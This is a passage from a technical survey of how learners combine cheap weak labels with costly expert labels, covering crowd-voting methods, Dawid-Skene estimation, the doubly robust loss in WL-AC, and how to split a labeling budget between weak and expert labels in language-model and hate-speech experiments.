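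**Mistakes near class boundaries.** *Learning from Weak Teachers* assumes that the weak teacher is least reliable near a class boundary. The learner receives weak labels for random examples and can ask the expert to label any example it chooses. Urner, Ben-David and Shamir proved that this setup reduces the number of expert labels needed if the data distribution meets certain conditions.

Resident D, who errs only between 0.58 and 0.62, fits this assumption well. D's labels alone place the threshold within that range, with at most 2 points of excess error, and the physician is needed only to locate it more precisely. Resident C does not fit the assumption, because C calls every image between 0.80 and 0.90 healthy, so neighboring images in that range have matching labels and look trustworthy. Zhang and Chaudhuri's method can handle mistakes like C's because it compares the two labelers directly.

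**Some perfect labelers.** Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, consider a large crowd in which a share α of the labelers is always right and the rest may answer in any way, even maliciously. If α is 70%, a majority vote will usually be right, but getting every label right would take more votes per image as the training set grows.

Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by voting heavily on only a few images:

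1. The learner uses large votes on a small set of images to train a rough classifier. For a target error of 1%, an error of 5% is good enough at this stage.
2. It goes through a larger set, asking one labeler at a time about each image. It drops the image as soon as most of the answers agree with the rough classifier. When the rough classifier is right, this takes at most 2.5 answers on average. The images that remain contain a much higher proportion of its mistakes, and the learner uses them to train a second classifier that concentrates on those mistakes.
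3. It trains a third classifier on images where the first two disagree, and the three then vote. If each has an error of 5% on its own kind of image, the vote has an error of at most 0.7%.

If more than half of the labelers are perfect, the learner needs no expert labels. It needs only a constant number of crowd labels per training image on average, and nobody has to label more than one image. If the fraction of perfect labelers, α, is less than half, the learner also needs an expert. It finds an image on which the crowd is split, asks the expert about it, and dismisses everyone who got it wrong. It needs at most 2/α of these questions, whatever the target error, and only one when α is 40%.

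This is a very small number of expert labels, but the assumptions are demanding. The target class must contain the true rule, which Zhang and Chaudhuri do not require, and some labelers must make no mistakes. If all the residents in the crowd learned the threshold 0.62 from the same textbook, they never disagree, so the learner never asks the expert and has 2 points of excess error. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that without perfect labelers, finding an accurate classifier becomes as hard as learning when no classifier in the class fits the labels. They can still identify the good labelers if more than half of the labelers have an error of at most ε and the rest have an error of at least 4ε. Two good labelers then disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of images, while a good and a bad labeler disagree on at least 3ε.

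**Independent labelers.** Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people who record facts about patients when nobody knows the true answers. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true labels, estimates each person's error rates from that guess, and uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stabilize.

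A learner can compute three residents' accuracies from how often they agree if the residents err independently and each is equally accurate on healthy and diseased images. Let a_i be resident i's accuracy and c_i = 2a_i − 1. Residents i and j agree at a rate of (1 + c_i c_j)/2, so the agreement rates give the products c_1c_2, c_1c_3 and c_2c_3. The learner can then compute c_1² = (c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)/(c_2c_3). If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. The learner also has to assume that the residents do better than chance, because three residents who always gave the opposite answers would agree just as often.

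Now suppose two residents always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, while a third is independent and 90% accurate. The first two agree on every image, and each agrees with the third on 66%. The same calculation gives the first two an accuracy of 100% and the third, the most accurate of the three, an accuracy of 66%. More images would only make these wrong estimates look more certain. A panel of AI judges can fail in the same way if the models make related mistakes.

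Later systems called *label models* apply the same idea to cheap rules, such as one that marks a film review as positive if it contains a certain word. Some assume that the rules make mistakes independently, and others try to model how the rules depend on each other. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) points out that these dependences are largely unknown in practice. A label model might then give each label in a group a probability above 0.9 when only 60% of them are right.

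They instead consider every pattern of true labels that is consistent with the rules' answers and estimated error rates, and report a range of probabilities. Suppose three rules are each wrong on 10% of examples and all three agree on 73%. If they err independently, their unanimous answer is wrong only 0.14% of the time. Without that assumption, it could be wrong up to 1.4% of the time. The range is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, so if those were estimated by assuming independence, the range still depends on that assumption.

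A few expert labels can help with this. *Active WeaSuL* (2021) uses them to learn how much weight to give each rule, so one expert answer affects the labels of many examples. An earlier method by Nashaat and colleagues instead replaced the weak labels only on the examples the expert had checked, which did little for the rest. On all three datasets in the study, the rules helped the learner early on, but ordinary active learning eventually overtook it, probably because reweighting the rules cannot correct a mistake they all share, whereas more expert labels can.

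## How can a learner use weak labels that are corrupted at random?

A learner can use Resident A's labels even though nobody can predict which images A will mislabel. To choose a classifier, the learner only needs to know how often each candidate disagrees with the physician. It can estimate that rate from A's labels, and a random sample of the physician's labels is enough to measure how far A's mistakes distort the estimate. Chen and colleagues built an active learning method on this idea in 2022, called Weak Labeler Active Cover (WL-AC).

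### The doubly robust loss

Suppose the learner wants to estimate the error of a classifier h. Every image x comes with a free weak label y_W. For each image, the learner also decides at random, with probability P, whether to ask the physician for the label y_O. Let Q be 1 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't. The image's score is

1[h(x) ≠ y_W] + (Q/P) · (1[h(x) ≠ y_O] − 1[h(x) ≠ y_W]),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first part marks h against the resident's label. The second part replaces the resident's mark with the physician's on the images the learner checked. It counts each replacement 1/P times, because each checked image stands in for 1/P images on average.

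Suppose the learner gets the physician's label with probability P = 0.1. If the classifier and the resident both label an image healthy and the physician labels it diseased, the classifier is wrong, so the right mark is 1, but the resident's label gives it 0. The score is 0 + 10 · (1 − 0) = 10 if the learner gets the physician's label and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.1 · 10 = 1, which is the right mark. If instead the classifier and the physician label an image healthy and the resident labels it diseased, the right mark is 0, but the resident's label gives it 1. The score is 1 + 10 · (0 − 1) = −9 if the learner gets the physician's label and 1 otherwise, so the average is 0.1 · (−9) + 0.9 · 1 = 0.

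Q/P is 1 on average, so the two terms that contain y_W cancel and only the physician's mark remains. The estimate is therefore *unbiased* however bad the weak labels are, whether their errors are random, systematic or malicious.

The learner must know P, and P must be above zero for every image that matters. Suppose a hospital shows the physician only the scans that the resident found difficult. The scans that the resident gets wrong with full confidence then have P = 0, and no reweighting can correct them. Wrong values of P do no harm if the weak labels are perfect, because the correction is then zero whatever its weight. Statisticians call the estimate *doubly robust* because it is right on average if either the weights or the weak labels are right, as Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023) prove in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*.

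*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces the correction to estimators from survey sampling in the 1970s. Prediction-powered inference now uses it to measure quantities such as averages. Chen and colleagues took it from work on bandits, problems in which a learner sees the payoff only for the action it chose.

### How much noise the correction adds

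Scores of 10 and −9 average out in the end, but they make the estimate noisy. If h disagrees with the physician on a share e of images and the resident disagrees with the physician on a share w, the variance per image is

e(1 − e) + w(1/P − 1).

The first term is ordinary sampling variation. The second comes from the random choice of which images to check. Only images on which the resident and the physician disagree contribute to it, because the correction is zero on all other images whether or not the learner checks them.

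Without weak labels, the learner would score each image as (Q/P) · 1[h(x) ≠ y_O]. The variance would then be e(1 − e) + e(1/P − 1), because the classifier's own errors now receive a weight of 10 or 0.

For a classifier with 20% error and P = 0.1, the variance is 0.16 + 9 × 0.20 = 1.96 without weak labels. A weak labeler with 5% error reduces it to 0.16 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.61, and one with 30% error raises it to 2.86. With 10,000 images and about 1,000 expert labels, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points without weak labels, 0.8 with the 5% labeler and 1.7 with the 30% labeler. A learner with the 5% labeler needs only 31% as many images, and so 31% as many expert labels, to match the precision of a learner without weak labels.

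Weak labels make the score more precise only if the weak labeler errs less often than the classifier being scored, so the break-even point is w = e. A fairer comparison is with a plain average of the physician's marks on the checked images, which ignores the weak labels and has a variance of 0.16/0.1 = 1.6 per image. To improve on that average, the weak labeler must meet a slightly stricter limit and err on less than about 16% of images.

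Unlike scoring one classifier, comparing two depends only on the images where they disagree. On each such image, the mean square of the difference between their scores is 1/P without weak labels and 1 + 4w(1/P − 1) with them, where w is now the resident's error rate on such images.

| Weak labeler's error | Scoring one classifier (20% error) | Comparing two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| No weak labels | 1.96 | 10.0 |
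| 5% | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 1.96 | 8.2 |
| 25% | 2.41 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 2.86 | 11.8 |
| 50% | 4.66 | 19.0 |

For comparing two classifiers, the break-even point is 25%, regardless of how good they are. Even a labeler who is always wrong increases the noise at most fourfold. Chen and colleagues say, more loosely, that weak labels never hurt a comparison by more than a constant factor but can hurt the score of a single classifier.

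WL-AC needs both kinds of estimate. It compares classifiers to find those worse than the best one, and rules a classifier out when the gap exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on the estimated error of the best classifier, which is a single score. Suppose the best classifier errs on 2% of images and the weak labeler on 10%. The weak labels would make the single score much noisier, so the algorithm needs a rule for dropping them.

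### One block of WL-AC

WL-AC extends Active Cover, an active learning method that Huang and colleagues published in 2015. Active Cover gives each image in the disagreement region its own query probability, rather than asking the expert about every one. This probability can be very low if the image is uninformative.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which most labels are coin flips and only a small share of images can help distinguish the best classifier from the others. Nearly every image still lies in the disagreement region, so ordinary disagreement-based learning wastes most of its queries. Active Cover can learn with its minimum query rate, and WL-AC keeps this advantage.

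The algorithm works through the stream of images in blocks, each no longer than all the earlier blocks together. A block has three phases.

1. **Testing the weak labeler.** The learner works out how many expert labels it would take to tell whether the weak labeler errs less than the current best classifier. If the test would cost more than the whole block would without weak labels, it skips the test and ignores the weak labels for this block. Otherwise it collects labels from both labelers inside the disagreement region, counts their disagreements and rounds the error rate up to be safe. It drops the weak labels for this block if their error is at least as high as the best classifier's. If they pass, the learner goes on testing with larger and larger samples until the test has used about as many expert labels as it expects to need for training.
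2. **Collecting training labels.** The learner takes a fresh batch of images. It infers the labels outside the disagreement region from the current best classifier. Inside the region, it asks the expert with a probability that it lowers in proportion to the weak labeler's error rate. In the proof, a probability of 4w times the original one is enough. If w is 5%, the learner therefore asks a fifth as often, and at 25% there is no reduction left. A minimum probability keeps the weights 1/P from becoming too large.
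3. **Updating the classifiers.** The learner scores the classifiers with the doubly robust loss on all the training data so far, keeps those close to the best one and recomputes the disagreement region. If it dropped the weak labels, it scores with the expert labels alone.

The test only counts mistakes inside the disagreement region, so a resident who often mislabels clear-cut images can still pass. The test also becomes harder to pass as the classifier improves. Roughly, a resident who errs on 10% of the images in the region passes if the best classifier errs on 20% of them and fails if it errs on 4%. In the second case, the rule loses some useful information, because the resident's 10% error rate is below the 25% break-even and the labels would still make comparisons more precise.

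### The cost of testing

The learner has to divide its expert labels between testing the weak labeler and training. Suppose a block would need 10,000 expert labels without weak labels, and the weak labeler is perfect but the learner doesn't know this. If the weak labeler makes no mistakes on t test labels, the learner can only conclude that the error rate is probably below about 1/t, so it still needs about 10,000/t expert labels for training.

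The total, t + 10,000/t, is lowest at t = 100, where the block needs 200 expert labels. Testing with only 10 labels would leave 1,000 to collect for training, and testing with 1,000 would use far more labels than it saves. The lowest total grows like the square root of the number of labels the block would otherwise need. These figures ignore constants, but they show why even a perfect weak labeler can't reduce the number of expert labels to zero. WL-AC balances testing and training without knowing the error rate in advance, because it stops testing when the number of labels used for testing is about equal to the number needed for training.

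### The guarantee

Chen and colleagues first prove that the weak labels do not make the result less accurate. After n images, the excess error is of the same order as that of Active Cover without weak labels.

Their Theorem 4.3 limits the number of expert labels. Let N be the expected number of queries in a block for the version without weak labels, and let w_max be the weak labeler's highest error rate on any image in the disagreement region. With high probability, the expected number of queries in the block is at most of the order of

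min{ N · κ · w_max + T + S, N }.

The first term is the training cost with weak labels. Its factor κ is 1 if the weak labeler errs equally often on every image in the region. T covers the cost of the test and of the minimum query probability. S is 0 if the weak labeler is accurate enough compared with the best classifier, and N otherwise.

The N at the end means that a malicious weak labeler can increase the number of expert labels the learner needs, but not the order of that number. In the proof, the learner may use up to N expert labels on a test that the weak labeler fails and then N more on training, which doubles the number used for the block.

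The savings are less certain than the formula suggests. The proof has a factor of 32 in front of N · κ · w_max, so the bound shows a saving only if κ · w_max is below 1/32, or about 3%. Resident A's error rate of 10% is far above that. A's labels may well reduce the number of expert labels needed in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Over all blocks, the number of expert labels used for testing grows with the best classifier's error divided by the target excess error, like the overhead in Zhang and Chaudhuri's method. WL-AC multiplies this ratio by the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the target class, while Zhang and Chaudhuri's method multiplies it by the VC dimension of the difference class. WL-AC therefore has the smaller overhead when the resident's mistakes are harder to describe than the physician's rule. The main terms are harder to compare because, according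 to Chen and colleagues, it remains unclear how their measure of the weak labeler's quality relates to Zhang and Chaudhuri's.

### What κ assumes

For a region D, κ(D) is the weak labeler's highest error rate on any image in D divided by its lowest. The learner needs κ(D) because the test measures only the average error rate, and two classifiers may differ on just the images where the weak labeler is worst. Multiplying the average by κ(D) gives an upper limit on the error rate for those images.

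If a resident errs at random on 4% of images in one half of the region and 6% in the other, κ is 1.5. The average error rate is 5% and the upper limit is 7.5%, so the learner can lower its query probability a great deal. If the error rates are 2% and 20%, κ is 10 and the average is 11%. The upper limit is over 100%, so the learner has to query as often as it would without the resident.

In the region from 0.55 to 0.65, Resident C is always wrong on one stretch and always right elsewhere, so κ is infinite and a difference classifier does best. With Resident A, the ranking of the methods is reversed. The table shows the share of questions in the region that would go to the physician, excluding the labels each method needs to train its difference classifier or test the resident. It assumes that A passes the test and that the learner knows A's error rate.

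| Resident | Difference classifier | WL-AC |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong at random on 10%) | About 95% | 40% |
| C (always wrong from 0.60 to 0.64) | 40% | 100% |

A learner could also combine the two methods. Suppose a resident is always right in one half of the region and errs at random on 5% of images in the other. WL-AC alone would not reduce the number of questions to the physician, because κ is infinite. If the region holds 30% of all images and the learner may miss disagreements on at most 0.1% of all images, a difference classifier alone would leave 43% of the questions to the physician. A learner that used a difference classifier to separate the two halves and the doubly robust loss in the unreliable half would leave only about 10%. Chen and colleagues list such a combination among their open questions.

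They describe their assumption as milder than assuming that the learner knows a suitable difference class. That is probably true for many weak labelers, but the assumption has three weaknesses.

The algorithm needs κ for every region as an input, and its test does not measure κ. To estimate κ, the learner would have to learn where the weak labeler errs more often, which is close to what a difference classifier learns. If the supplied κ is too low, the scores are still unbiased but noisier than the algorithm allows for, so it may rule out the best classifier.

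κ can also get worse when the resident gets better. A resident who errs on 1% of images everywhere has a κ of 1. If this resident stopped making mistakes in half of the region, κ would become infinite and the theorem would no longer promise any saving.

Expert labels are also least necessary when κ = 1, because weak labels with uniform random noise can identify the best classifier on their own. The doubly robust loss is more valuable when the error rate varies somewhat, or when such variation can't be ruled out.

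### The tests on corrupted digits

Chen and colleagues tested WL-AC on MNIST-C, a dataset of handwritten digits with 16 kinds of corruption added to the images. Each version has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The learner was a two-layer convolutional neural network trained to classify digits covered in impulse noise. It received the images in blocks of 1,000, with 600 labeled images set aside for validation. The results are averages over five random seeds.

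There were three kinds of weak labeler:

- **Noisy annotators** gave a wrong digit at random, at the same rate on every image.
- **Localized labelers** were right only on images that a previously trained network found uncertain.
- **Pre-trained classifiers** had learned from clean digits or from digits with motion blur or dotted lines, so impulse noise was new to them.

With noisy annotators, WL-AC needed up to 80% fewer expert labels than the methods without weak labels, but it saved labels only at noise levels below 0.5. At 0.5, it lost even uncertainty sampling's advantage over random sampling, possibly because the learner could neither rely on the weak labels nor quickly detect that they were bad. At higher noise levels, it did about as well as passive learning.

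The savings also shrank as training went on. The network became more accurate than the annotators, and the algorithm stopped using their labels, as expected from the break-even at w = e. Localized labelers remained useful for longer when the learner concentrated on uncertain images. Their advantage also faded when the learner sampled images at random.

The pre-trained classifiers are the most realistic of the three because their mistakes come from a real mismatch between two tasks. With these classifiers, WL-AC needed about 40% as many expert labels as passive learning and 56% as many as active learning without weak labels.

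These results from a small 2022 test are encouraging. The baselines were passive learning and uncertainty sampling, neither of which used the weak labels. A network trained on the weak labels alone, or on a simple mixture of weak and expert labels, might also have beaten these baselines, especially when the annotators' mistakes were uniform.

The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorems in ways the theorems don't cover. It sets κ to 1 without checking. It uses uncertainty sampling instead of the disagreement region, and a single query probability instead of an optimization that gives each image its own. The learner sees all the unlabeled images of the next block in advance. It trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, and measures the best classifier's error on the validation images. With 600 validation images, an estimated error of 2% has a standard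 error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the decision to drop a weak labeler of similar accuracy depends partly on chance.

### Larger models

Zhu and colleagues later tested the doubly robust loss on larger models, using ImageNet100, a set of about 120,000 photographs in 100 classes. They compared it with training on a mixture of weak and expert labels treated alike, a baseline missing from the digit experiments. A vision transformer trained with the doubly robust loss was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the mixture when 20% of the images had expert labels, and 5.3 points more accurate when 80% did.

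The gains were much less consistent elsewhere. With only 100 images per class and longer training, the doubly robust loss reached 25.3% accuracy against 24.9% for the mixture when half the images had expert labels, but 13.5% against 13.9% when a fifth did. In a test on detecting objects around self-driving cars, its mean average precision was 12.3 against 11.6 with a sixteenth of the expert labels, but 27.5 against 28.4 with a quarter.

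Zhu and colleagues also found that training directly on the doubly robust loss could be unstable, so they phased in the correction. The formula suggests that the instability arises because the weak label enters the loss with a negative weight on a checked image where the labelers disagree. With cross-entropy, a network can then lower its loss without limit by assigning the weak label a probability ever closer to zero. If a quarter of the examples have expert labels, this amounts to training toward a target of 4 on an image where the expert label is 1 and the weak label is 0.

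*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) gives weak labels a weight λ between 0 and 1, instead of either using them fully or dropping them. The learner ignores the weak labels at λ = 0 and uses the full doubly robust loss at λ = 1. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ because λ multiplies two terms that cancel on average.

A partial weight can make even a poor labeler useful. In the example with a 20% classifier and P = 0.1, the labeler with 30% error raised the variance from 1.96 to 2.86. If that labeler's mistakes are random, a λ of about 0.37 lowers the variance to 1.50. For training by gradient descent, Shoham and colleagues derive the best weight as

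λ* = [1/(1 + r)] · σ²/(σ² + σ_e²),

where r is the number of expert-labeled examples divided by the number of examples with only weak labels. σ² measures how much the gradients vary from example to example under expert labels, and σ_e² measures how much the errors in the weak labels add. The learner knows neither, so the algorithm adjusts λ during training, and Shoham and colleagues prove that this costs little compared with knowing the best value from the start. In their experiments, the method did better than both ordinary mixing and a fixed λ when the weak labeler was poor on one subgroup of the data.

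In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test on a large generative model. They trained two older image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to favor the output that people prefer in each pair. People labeled 1,250 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, labeled another 3,750. The table shows PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, for one of their two datasets.

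| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 weak, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 weak, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With the correction, 1,250 human labels did about as well as 5,000. Without it, adding the weak labels made Stable Diffusion 1.5 slightly worse. About 20 people judged some 800 pairs of images without knowing which model had made them. They preferred the corrected model to the mixed one on visual quality in 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Overall, they still slightly preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels.

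The correction helped most when the weak labels were systematically wrong. On the dataset in the table, Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on 83% of pairs, and the correction added 0.20 and 0.22 to the PickScore of the mixed models. On the other dataset, it agreed with them on 93%, and the correction added only 0.02 and 0.03. When Pham and colleagues flipped labels at random instead, the correction added 0.09 even when half of the weak labels were wrong. A smaller gain makes sense here because random mistakes like Resident A's largely cancel out without any correction. Chen and colleagues introduced the correction partly to cope with random corruption, but in training on a fixed set of labels it seems to help mainly by protecting against systematic error.

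The weak labeler should also be independent of the expert labels that correct it. When Pham and colleagues used the model's own predictions as weak labels, the correction raised the PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84. A model that has already learned from the human labels agrees with them unusually well, so the correction barely reflects its mistakes on other examples.

For language models, Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to DPO with an AI judge as the weak labeler. Their method also handles human labels from an older dataset in which a different model wrote the responses. It gives more weight to pairs the current model would have been likely to produce, which requires knowing or estimating how likely each response was under both models. On sentiment, summarization and dialogue tasks, the method beat simple mixtures of human and AI labels and came close to training on only clean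 labels. Some of those clean labels came from other models that stood in for people, so the results are weaker evidence of agreement with human judgment than the comparison suggests.

The learner doesn't choose which examples the expert labels in any of these four studies. They support WL-AC's central correction, but they don't test its active sampling or its rule for dropping weak labels on anything larger than the two-layer network of 2022.

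## How should a fixed budget be divided between cheap and expert labels?

The methods so far are meant to save expert labels, and they treat weak ones as free or nearly free. Anyone with a fixed budget also has to decide how much to spend on each kind. Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off for language models in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*.

The experiments used yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a question is right. The weak labeler was Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and the learner was the larger Llama-3 8B. The datasets' own answers served as expert labels. An expert label cost $1 in a made-up currency and a weak label cost $0.10. The learner trained first on weak labels and then on expert labels for different examples. Some labels in each stage were set aside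 for deciding when to stop training, and these also counted toward the budget.

### Three regimes

The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks. The last two columns follow from the prices and are approximate.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Labels bought | Weak share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 weak | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 1,200 weak, 135 expert | About half |
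| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 420 weak, 980 expert | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 4,100 expert | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose call the smallest budgets *quantity-dominant*. Sixty-five expert labels are too few to train on, while 650 weak labels are accurate enough to improve the model.

At $257 the learner is in the *mixed* regime, where it can't afford to rely on the expert alone. It can buy enough weak labels to learn nearly all it can from them, and after that another dollar is better spent on the expert.

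Large budgets are *quality-dominant*. The learner can buy so many expert labels that more labels would barely help, and weak labels would mostly add mistakes. The $1,025 budget is close to this point. Weak labels make up 30% of its labels but only 4% of its spending. Averaged over five tasks, the best choice for budgets of $1,024 or more was to buy only expert labels.

The boundaries depend on the weak labeler. When a 4-billion-parameter model supplied the weak labels, weak labels alone did better, and mixing them with expert labels helped less. Changing the price of a weak label had little effect on the overall pattern.

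None of the budgets include the cost of training the weak labeler. The small Qwen model had learned each task from 8,000 correct labels, which at $1 each would cost about twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving out this cost is reasonable if the model stands in for a resident who is already trained. A project that had to train its own weak labeler from expert labels would need to count their cost, which would change the calculation considerably.

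### Larger models and better prompts

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment with models of different sizes on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The weak labels came from an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, and were 70.2% accurate. Training on 256 or 1,024 expert labels brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten expert labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

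A few hundred labels can't teach a model the contents of an exam. But after training on them, the models answered new questions on unrelated subjects, so they must have learned most of the answers earlier, from ordinary text. The labels mainly show the model which task to do. If a larger model needs fewer examples for this, expert labels reach diminishing returns at a smaller budget, and a few correct labels serve the buyer better than many that may be wrong.

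Mallen and Belrose call their evidence for this trend weak. GPT-4o-mini also differed from the Llama models in ways other than size, since it kept its original output layer and OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions. The explanation also applies only to tasks the model has already learned to do. A large model may have learned a lot of medicine and still be unable to predict one hospital's rule for borderline scans.

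Better prompts can also reduce the number of labels needed. When Mallen and Belrose put two solved examples before every question during training, accuracy rose from 70% to 75% with a budget of $65 and from 82% to 84% with $1,025, but stayed at 77% with $257. It hardly mattered whether the labels on these examples were right, which fits the idea that the examples only show the model what the task is.

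They also tried *uncertainty sampling*, which assigns the expert labels to the examples where the model's prediction is closest to 50–50 after the weak stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 and made no difference at the other budgets. Results varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, so that gain may be due to chance. The method also needs an expert available between the two stages of training.

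### A formula for the split

The best split is easier to calculate when the learner uses weak labels in a doubly robust estimate. Suppose the aim is to measure the error e of a single classifier. The learner buys n weak labels and has the expert check m of those examples at random, and the weak labeler errs at rate w. The variance from the previous section can be rewritten as

(e(1 − e) − w)/n + w/m.

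If a weak label costs c_W and an expert label costs c_O, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

m/n = √(w/(e(1 − e) − w)) · √(c_W/c_O).

For a classifier with 20% error and a weak labeler with 5% error, the first square root is 0.67. If the expert costs ten times as much as the weak labeler, the learner should have the expert check about 21% of the examples, which takes two thirds of the budget. If the expert costs a hundred times as much, the fraction checked falls only to 7%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the price ratio, and the expert's share of the budget rises to 87%.

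*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a square-root rule of this kind for evaluating AI systems with a cheap AI judge. Its experiments used GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, as the expert. GPT-5 scored only 5% of the answers, fewer than the rule recommends, but the resulting rankings of the systems were 94% accurate.

Under this rule, m/n doesn't depend on the budget, so doubling the budget doubles the number of labels of each kind. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, by contrast, the weak share fell from 100% to zero as the budget grew. This happened because ordinary training doesn't correct the weak labels' bias, and once the learner can afford enough expert labels, the harm from that bias outweighs the benefit of the extra data.

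There may also be more than two kinds of annotation to buy. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) considers human labels alongside cheaper human judgments about which of two AI outputs is better. For each example, its method sets the probability of buying a label, a comparison or nothing, to minimize the variance of the final estimate for a given expected cost.

The price of labels can also affect which examples to label. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied search systems in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, where a label marks a passage as relevant to a query. When labels were expensive, covering more queries worked better than labeling more passages per query. When language models provided cheap labels, doing both helped.

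### Two tests on hate speech

Hakimi and colleagues compared cheap and expensive labels for German TikTok comments at real prices. They trained four encoders, which are small language models suited to classification. The table gives the encoders' macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that weights the hostile and harmless classes equally.

| Encoder | 3,800 crowd labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels (under $30) |
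|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

The cheap labels did better on three of the four encoders, which seems to contradict Mallen and Belrose, whose learner used no cheap labels once the budget could cover 4,000 expert ones.

The middle column explains most of the difference. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from either source were about equally good with three encoders, and GPT-5.2's labels produced a better classifier with the fourth. Each crowd label in the training set came from a single worker, while the test labels were majority votes of at least three. The expensive training labels were therefore noisy too, and paying more for them bought little extra quality. Mallen and Belrose compared a very small model's guesses with correct answers, which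 differ much more in quality.

The german-bert encoder did worse with 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels than with 3,800. The trend with model size would predict the opposite, since the encoders are much smaller than Llama-3 8B. Hakimi and colleagues didn't train on a mixture of the two sources, so their results can't show whether also spending, say, $50 on crowd labels would have helped.

Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) tested mixtures of model and human labels in *Self-Train, Then Buy*. They adapted a BERT classifier trained on one English hate-speech dataset to another, for all six ordered pairs of three datasets. They trained it on the new posts that Llama-3 8B labeled with at least 85% confidence, then added human labels for randomly chosen posts. The table shows the average AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one.

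| Human labels bought | Human labels only | Human and Llama labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 | 0.189 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 | 0.008 |

With 200 human labels, the mixture scores far higher than human labels alone, but only 0.004 higher than Llama's labels alone. With 2,000 human labels, adding Llama's labels barely raises the score. Mallen and Belrose found the same progression from relying on weak labels to hardly needing them. But Shubeli and colleagues don't count weak labels against the budget, so adding them never means using fewer human labels.

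When the weak labeler is inaccurate, its labels stop helping at a smaller number of expert labels. OLMo-1B, a much smaller model than Llama, got 41% of its high-confidence labels wrong, compared with 22% for Llama. Adding OLMo-1B's labels raised the AUC by 0.032 with 200 human labels and lowered it by 0.003 with 2,000.

A classifier trained on a mixture of weak and human labels also may not beat the weak labeler itself. Llama's own predictions averaged an AUC of 0.874. In the main tests, the best mixtures needed 200 to 800 human labels to beat the best option without any. On the official test set for one of the three datasets, and on a separate benchmark, ToxiGen, the mixtures that Shubeli and colleagues tried still trailed the strong language models after 2,000 human labels. A team that can afford to run the large model on every post may not need the smaller classifier.

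### Choosing a labeler for each item

A budget can also be divided item by item, with easy items going to a cheap labeler and hard ones to an expert. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this with three sources: a fast language model, a slower one that reasons at length before answering, and a human expert. Each item gets an uncertainty score U between 0 and 1, for example one minus the average probability that the fast model gave to the words in its answer. Two thresholds, u₁ and u₂, decide who labels it:

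- If U is at most u₁, the fast model labels the item.
- If U is between u₁ and u₂, the reasoning model labels it.
- If U is above u₂, the expert labels it.

Higher thresholds are cheaper but allow more mistakes. To set them, the learner takes a calibration sample and buys expert labels for most of it. For each pair of thresholds, it estimates the error rate of the labels the rule would produce and adds a margin for sampling error. It then picks the cheapest pair for which the estimate plus the margin is below the target error rate.

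Suppose the target is 5% and a pair of thresholds gives 3% wrong labels on the calibration sample. If the sample has 1,000 fully checked examples, the margin for 95% confidence is 1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or 0.9 percentage points. Adding it to the 3% gives 3.9%, which is under the target, so the pair passes. With only 100 examples, the margin is 2.8 points and the total is 5.8%, so the learner has to choose lower thresholds and send more items to the expert.

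The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty score is poor. If a model is often confident and wrong, its mistakes appear in the calibration sample and lower the thresholds. As with Zhang and Chaudhuri's difference classifier, poor predictions of where the weak labeler errs increase the labeling cost but don't reduce accuracy. The guarantee does require new items to resemble the calibration sample.

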